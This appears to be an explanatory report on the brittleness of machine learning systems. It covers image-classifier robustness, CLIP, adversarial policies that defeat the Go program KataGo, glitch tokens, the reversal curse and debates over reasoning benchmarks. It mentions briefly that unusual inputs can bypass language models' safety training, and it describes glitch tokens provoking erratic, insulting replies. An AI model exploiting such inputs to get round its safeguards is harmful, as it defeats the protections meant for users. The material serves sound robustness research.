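These comparisons give each network design a single score. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. All 50 networks scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the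 ordinary test gave almost no indication of its accuracy on corrupted images.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. Several solutions fit the training data equally well, and the random seed determines which one a network learns. This becomes a problem when the networks behave differently on other data. By contrast, if a shortcut improves performance on the training data, every network trained on those data should learn it.

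One of their case studies concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. The researchers made ten copies of a diagnostic network that differed only in the random values at the start of the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC, a measure of how well they ranked patients, varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The smaller number of photographs from the new camera could not easily explain the difference. Two copies gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth. The ordinary test would therefore not show which of the two was better for a clinic with the new camera.

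Training on more data raised accuracy but did not remove the variation between copies of the same network. A larger network first trained on 300 million images averaged 52.0% accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with 25.9% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet images with heavily altered contrast, however, the standard deviation in accuracy between copies of the larger network was still about 20 times as large as on the ordinary test.

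### Effective robustness

A more accurate network usually does better on changed images too, so it is easy to mistake a gain in overall accuracy for a gain in robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust because it loses less accuracy, even though the second is still slightly more accurate on the new data.

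To separate the two, they used the fact that ordinary networks lie close to a line when their accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on the original test. They defined effective robustness as the height above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy predicted from the original test

Recht and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a network's accuracy on ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set, from its accuracy on the original. For a network that scores 75% on the original, the line predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63.1%. If the network scores 63% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is about zero, although it has lost 12 points. If it scores 68%, its effective robustness is about 5 points. A network that lost no accuracy would score 75%, about 12 points above the line.

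Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs, even if they helped with artificial noise or blur. Adversarial training did make networks steadier across neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 points in one test. But it also lowered their baseline accuracy, so they still got fewer of the hardest frames right than comparable networks without it.

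Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only approach that helped on several kinds of natural data. The gains were small. The largest on the tests that used separately collected images was around 2 points, and one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues thought that progress would "likely require new algorithmic ideas". Barbu and colleagues had suggested that larger changes to network design might bring the next big improvement. Both groups expected diminishing returns from more data, though neither had said that networks could not learn to recognise objects.

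### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. CLIP learned to predict which text belongs with which image. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification.

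The best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, to about 70%, half the drop of most ImageNet networks. The line fitted to other networks predicts 64.4% for a network with CLIP's ImageNet score, so CLIP's effective robustness was nearly 6 points. On a range of natural image tests, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the changed data.

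Years of work on special techniques had produced almost no improvement on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A network of standard design then improved on both after training on a vast collection of data from the web, which supported researchers who believed that more training data would help.

CLIP's developers were more cautious. When they fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but to their surprise, average accuracy on the changed data fell slightly. Zero-shot CLIP also scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. Its training data contained almost no similar images. The developers wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". They thought CLIP got around the problem because it was trained on so much data that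 few test images were unfamiliar, and they called it naive to assume that this would always work.

### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Fang and colleagues considered five of them as possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text phrases in testing, and the loss function that matches images with text. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images alone, because training on a random subset of the same images lowers a network's accuracy but leaves the network on the same line.

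To isolate the effect of text, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images and text using CLIP's method and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both lay close to the usual line, so learning from text had not made the first network more robust.

They also tried the reverse, using 15 million varied images from Flickr. They trained a network first on the images alone, and then on class labels that a program had assigned by searching the captions for class names. Without a language model, the network performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Text helps indirectly, because web captions let researchers use varied images that nobody has labelled. *Interpreting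 CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust, and that further training on ImageNet made robust models less robust.

CLIP may also have benefited from seeing some of the test images during training. Its developers searched for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which raised overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) nevertheless attributes CLIP's robustness on natural images at least partly to overlap. Overlap cannot fully explain that robustness, because ObjectNet's photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. The 2024 study also found that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes or adversarial attacks, so varied training images did not protect it against every kind of change.

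### The tests in 2026

Researchers still use ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and related tests, as in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). But errors in ImageNet itself make small differences hard to interpret. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked its 50,000 test images and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. With corrected labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet, but by 5–6% for large language models that also take images. Under the old labels, many of the language models' correct answers had evidently been counted as mistakes. The wrong labels may also make such models look more robust than they are, because an original score that is too low makes the drop on new data look smaller.

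Some tests remain hard for image networks of moderate size. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, tested several networks with up to 304 million parameters, including versions of CLIP. The networks scored 27.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong. They scored 19.7% on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures. People had checked those pictures and could confirm what they showed, so the test still shows a gap between these networks and human viewers.

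Sivakumar and colleagues also built their own test, in which a language model adds details to a simple caption, an image generator draws the scene, and a separate detector checks that the original object is still visible. The program keeps the picture that is hardest for a weaker model and repeats the process. After three rounds, "a photo of a dragonfly" had become a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and by about 23% for models that answer questions about pictures.

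The program chose pictures that cause errors, and a detector rather than a person checked them, so these drops do not measure how far the models fall short of human performance. The eight question-answering models came from families such as Qwen, Gemma and Mistral and did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini, so the strongest models of 2026 may lose less accuracy. But pictures chosen to mislead one model also misled the others, as adversarial examples do, although the changes in these pictures are easy to see.

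## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

Image classifiers have seldom been clearly better than people at recognising objects, so their brittleness might only mean that they are not yet good enough. Researchers can test this idea with the board game Go, because Go programs have been stronger than any person for years. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion, by four games to one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee's description of such programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated".

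The strongest Go programs learn by self-play, playing millions of games against themselves and adjusting their networks to choose better moves. This seemed likely to protect them against brittleness. If a program has a weakness, its copy can exploit it to win, and further training should then remove it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play also converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play offers no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps switching to whatever beats its last version cycles through the three moves forever. Wang, Gleave and colleagues still expected a Go program to be unusually hard to exploit, which is why they chose to attack one in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They cite a 2020 argument that games such as Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players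 improve.

### A blocker that never stands up

The first warning came from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which used a game where a simulated humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained both robots by self-play. Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's parameters and trained a new blocker solely to beat it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's own training. They call the result an adversarial policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that is trained to make a particular opponent play badly.

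The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, but the runner failed to get past it in 86% of the games, compared with 47% against a normal blocker.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner and fed it a fixed, typical one instead. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. The blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

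After further training against this blocker, the runner learned to win. The researchers then repeated the attack and found another blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically interfering with it. But these robots were well below human ability, so a more capable program might still have been safe.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's network takes a board position and gives a probability for each next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. The program searches ahead by trying sequences of moves, and each step of this search is called a visit. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above 128 visits per move.

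The researchers froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its parameters.

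The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. After reaching the latest version, it faced increasing amounts of search. Training took about a million games and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

An earlier adversary used a cruder trick, getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. A game of Go ends when both players pass. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo, playing without search, passed and lost in 247, although it had put its chance of winning above 99.5%. It lost under rules it had trained on. Some people suggested that it was following the human custom of agreeing which stones are dead before counting the score, but Wang and colleagues had turned off the settings for this. They then banned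 KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new adversary, which exploited a far more serious weakness.

### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and the stones do not move afterwards. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

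The new adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as even a beginner might see, but it usually doesn't, and the adversary captures the whole ring and wins.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary began the small group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have escaped at any time before move 189. In most games it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% almost throughout, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

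The table gives the adversary's win rate against the version of KataGo that could pass freely.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it doesn't always prevent losing moves. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. Searching this much is also slow. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware.

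The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and a public Go server ranked it at about a novice's level.

### Other programs and a human player

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves.

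Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to build the ring without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone outside the team, the strongest one then available on the server. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs, including FineArt, a closed commercial system. The method is simple enough to teach, unlike most adversarial examples for image classifiers, which no person could work out by hand.

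### Why the program misjudges the ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information may return to its starting point without the network detecting this. The network would then count the same empty points several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

There is good evidence that the ring shape matters. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu pointed out that KataGo handles similar problems when there is no large ring. In many misjudged positions, breaking the ring corrects KataGo's evaluation, even if the small group is still surrounded.

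Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal outputs on pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. In layer 26, a few of the 256 channels (sets of outputs covering the whole board) differed strongly between the two positions. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show where the network responds to the ring, but the error may begin in an earlier layer, and the double counting remains a hypothesis.

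Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play probably gave KataGo few chances to learn about them. Developers already knew of other blind spots in Go programs, such as the ladder, a simple chase across the board that is among the first tactics beginners learn. Wu had dealt with ladders by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to KataGo's inputs, a fix that is possible only for a weakness someone has noticed.

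### Three attempted repairs

Wu began to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo with 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's repair and two defences of their own by training new adversaries against each defended program. They considered Go a favourable case for robustness because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and it is easy to explain to a novice how to defend the ring.

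| Defence | New adversary's method | Program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Wu's training positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Wu's training positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
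| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a new attack, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then tries to capture back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so the adversary can rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack was much weaker against a program that searched more. After Wu added examples of the gift to the training positions, that adversary won none of 200 games.

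The second defence was adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, given a moderate amount of search, but it didn't learn to handle rings in general. Each new adversary varied the size or position of the ring or the stones inside it, though a person would find all these variations equally easy to answer. A separate adversary, trained with about 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games when that program searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defence had therefore made attacks harder, at least against a program that searches deeply.

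The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional design was a cause of the weakness. Wu had suggested that this design might lead the network to learn a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They trained the new network from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an adversary trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

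The weakness therefore does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. They did not test another way of training, so the cause could also be deep learning more generally. A much deeper transformer might also do better, although theirs misjudged a ring even on a small 11 × 11 board.

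*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs reduced what the paper calls the average probability of being attacked by the ring adversary from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the paper leaves the design of new attacks to future work, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested did worse once they had trained an adversary against it.

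### Average strength and the frozen opponent

KataGo is strong against ordinary opponents. People had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the ring before their attack. Their adversary's 97% win rate measures how badly KataGo can do against an opponent that looks for its mistakes, not how often it loses in normal use. KataGo's great strength on average did not prevent those mistakes.

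Greater strength may even have made this attack more effective. As the vision transformer improved during training, it lost more often to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a very early version of KataGo was harder to trap with the later attacks. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save it, though it did not seem to understand the danger any better than stronger versions did.

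A sceptical reader could object that it is unfair to test a frozen program. Nobody can play Go perfectly, so every fixed player has weaknesses, and an attacker with a million practice games should find some of them. A human champion who lost to the same trick twice would change tactics, but the program can't. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that people can play a program many times and adjust to it while the program stays the same.

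The objection is a good reason not to treat the adversary as a better player than KataGo, but it is less convincing as a defence of KataGo's robustness. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so a real attacker would also face a fixed opponent. Pelrine's wins did not depend on a million practice games, and the method worked against programs that the adversary had never trained on. An ordinary human player would not make these mistakes even once.

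Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might resist attacks better if it kept learning during them, but they did not test this. KataGo did change between attacks, because its public training continued and new versions often came out several times a month. Wu's updates stopped the adversaries he knew about, but the researchers trained new adversaries that beat the versions of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 by capturing a ring of stones.

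## Language models that fail on reworded, reversed or padded questions

A Go program only receives legal board positions, but a language model accepts any text, so there are far more ways to change its input without changing the right answer. Large language models are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. From 2023, researchers found that models able to write essays and computer code could fail to repeat a single word, recall a fact in reverse or ignore a useless detail in a school maths problem. HANS and similar tests had already shown that smaller models relied on overlapping words, but these failures affected some of the best models of their day. Unusual inputs can also bypass language models' safety training.

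### Words a model has hardly ever seen

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The usual procedure for building a tokenizer starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. A string that is common in the sample therefore gets its own token, even if it is rare everywhere else.

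Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller sample of text, and then train the model on other text. If a string from the sample rarely appears in the training text, the model has little chance to learn what its token means. The token's embedding stays close to its starting value or shrinks towards zero.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", that made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically. They called this a "previously undocumented failure mode". The replies included insults. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI seemed to have fixed ChatGPT, but GPT-3 models still gave very strange answers. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* works from a list of 140 of these tokens and traces where they came from.

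Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect these tokens automatically. A token that never appears in training is never the right prediction, so training pushes the output values of all such tokens in the same direction. They measured how close each token's values were to those of tokens known to be unused. In most models they could also check whether the token's input embedding had stayed unusually small. They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if none of the prompts led the model to give it a probability of at least 1%.

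Every model Land and Bartolo tested had some of these tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of its vocabulary. They arise when a model and its tokenizer learn from different data, as a comparison of two models with the same tokenizer shows. GPT-NeoX learned from the same data as the tokenizer, and only 10 of its 993 suspicious tokens failed the test. OLMo learned from different data, and 178 of 993 failed. A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file that repeated a very long variable name.

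Replacing the tokenizer removes the old problem tokens but can introduce new ones. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings that Land and Bartolo tried. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer, and its own problem tokens include phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Some strings caused errors in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none of those strings did in Claude 3. Researchers understand this failure better than most of the others in this report, and developers can check for it in a small test run before training the full model.

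### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, call this such a basic form of generalisation "that it seems trivial", but found that language models failed at it.

The researchers used invented people so that the models could not already know the facts. GPT-4 made up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The researchers wrote 30 facts with the name always first and another 30 with the description always first, wording each fact in 30 different ways. A third group gave facts in both orders, so that the model had a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. They then trained GPT-3 further on all three groups and asked about the first two in new wording.

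| Order in the training sentences | Correct when the question used the same order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is partly due to strict marking, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. On the reversed questions, which gave a description and asked for the name, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models, more data and a different model family made no difference.

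The training loss suggests why. When a model learns from a sentence that starts with the name, the part of the loss that concerns the description is

−log P(description | name)

Training lowers the loss by changing what the model stores about the name, so that the description becomes more likely to follow. The loss does not reward a higher P(name | description), the probability needed for the reversed question. Berglund and colleagues offered this explanation only as a sketch. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports it by comparing models with different training objectives. On one reversal task, GLM, which learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, scored about 80%, while Llama, an ordinary next-word predictor, scored 0%. A new training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

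Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked for the famous child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4 saw in which order, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. But Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

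The failure affects only facts that a model has to recall. If the prompt contains "A is B", GPT-4 easily concludes that B is A. Berglund and colleagues thought that very large training sets might hide the problem, because such sets state most useful facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that many facts are too rare to appear in both orders, even with the entire internet as training data. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. People may also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as a fall in accuracy from 96.7% to almost zero.

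### School maths problems with new numbers

By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a popular set of primary school maths problems. Because the problems were public, the models might have seen them in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by rewriting the problems.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range of values and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions. The team checked ten versions of each template by hand and also reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

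They made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that change the calculation, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10. For another set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

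| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The irrelevant clauses hurt performance the most, and most models hardly improved when shown eight worked solutions to the same question without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They also wrote that, based on current results, more training data would not improve models' reasoning.

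### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

The drops in the table's second column are small for the best models, and some may be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, although it came from only 100 questions. The usual formula for the uncertainty of such a score is

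standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With an accuracy of 85% on 100 questions, Phi-3-mini's score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The score fell by 4.3 points, which is not much more than this chance variation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in a later version of their paper that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. The formula treats each answer like the toss of a weighted coin. They argued that a model that truly understood a question would answer every version correctly, whatever the names, so any variation between versions is a sign of weakness. This is a fair standard for an ideal reasoner, but they admit that people also make occasional mistakes. Variation between versions also doesn't show that a model does worse on new questions than on the original ones.

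Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and five of those eight showed none under any of four other prompt formats.

They also found that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, and that this accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. Arithmetic errors could explain part of Gemma 2 9B's 7.9-point drop, but not most of it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed arithmetic as a cause because the model got 98.3% of its calculations right on the new questions, against 98.9% on the originals. But over a problem with five calculations, that difference could lower the score by almost three points,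 if the errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

None of this applies to the irrelevant clauses, which lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 32 points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 retest of that result on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each was truly irrelevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of 945. For example, it rejected a clause about an item having been on sale for €12 last month, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use.

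With all 945 clauses, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. With only the 117 accepted clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the range of chance. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, so the difference must come mainly from the questions rather than from two years of progress. According to the post, it was reasonable for the models to treat a detail as relevant because it was included in the question.

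That is probably too generous to the models of 2024. The kiwi question isn't ambiguous to a careful reader, and not all of the other clauses that misled them are ambiguous either. The filter may also be partly circular, because a language model could judge a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the clause misleads other models. When Claude Opus also judged the clauses, the two models often disagreed, and one accepted 36% while the other accepted 12%. But scores did not fall significantly under either selection. The new test is good evidence that strong models can ignore clearly irrelevant details, and that unclear questions caused some of the original drop.

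### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers train them to do so by rewarding correct results. In June 2025, another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested several of these models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time, and a program checked every move.

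The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player can move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

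On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on hard ones both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, began to fail sharply at 7 or 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also wrote out less reasoning, though they had room for much more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, perhaps because the web has fewer examples of it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

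Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzles had measured the wrong thing. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest error was in the River Crossing puzzle. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for about 12 disks at most. The limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models stop early to keep their answers short, as some had stated in their output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models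 nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials to give a reliable success rate. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model might write it from memory and still be unable to carry out the steps.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. In Hanoi puzzles with 8 disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. A constant error rate per move cannot explain this, because at that rate the models would also fail about half of the 31-move puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever failed those.

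Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both arguments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, to keep each answer short. The model still had trouble at about 8 disks, which suggests that the length of the answers was not the main problem. On River Crossing, however, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

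Each side was therefore right about one puzzle. Reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes in a long routine procedure that a patient person could follow, and the River Crossing scores exaggerated their weakness. Neither result supports a general claim that such models can't reason.

### Uneven ability in 2026

Results from 2026 make that general claim hard to defend. OpenAI has reported progress on open problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had long failed to solve, in fields such as geometry and cryptography. These problems had no published solutions to copy, so imitation of familiar solutions, in the narrow sense that Mirzadeh and colleagues meant, does not fully explain the progress.

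These results do not show that the newer models would pass every test in this section. Mathematicians and AI systems can both discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that works. The puzzle tests allowed only one answer and no outside tools, and counted a single wrong move as a failure. A model could be good at finding new ideas and still be unreliable at carrying out 255 simple steps.

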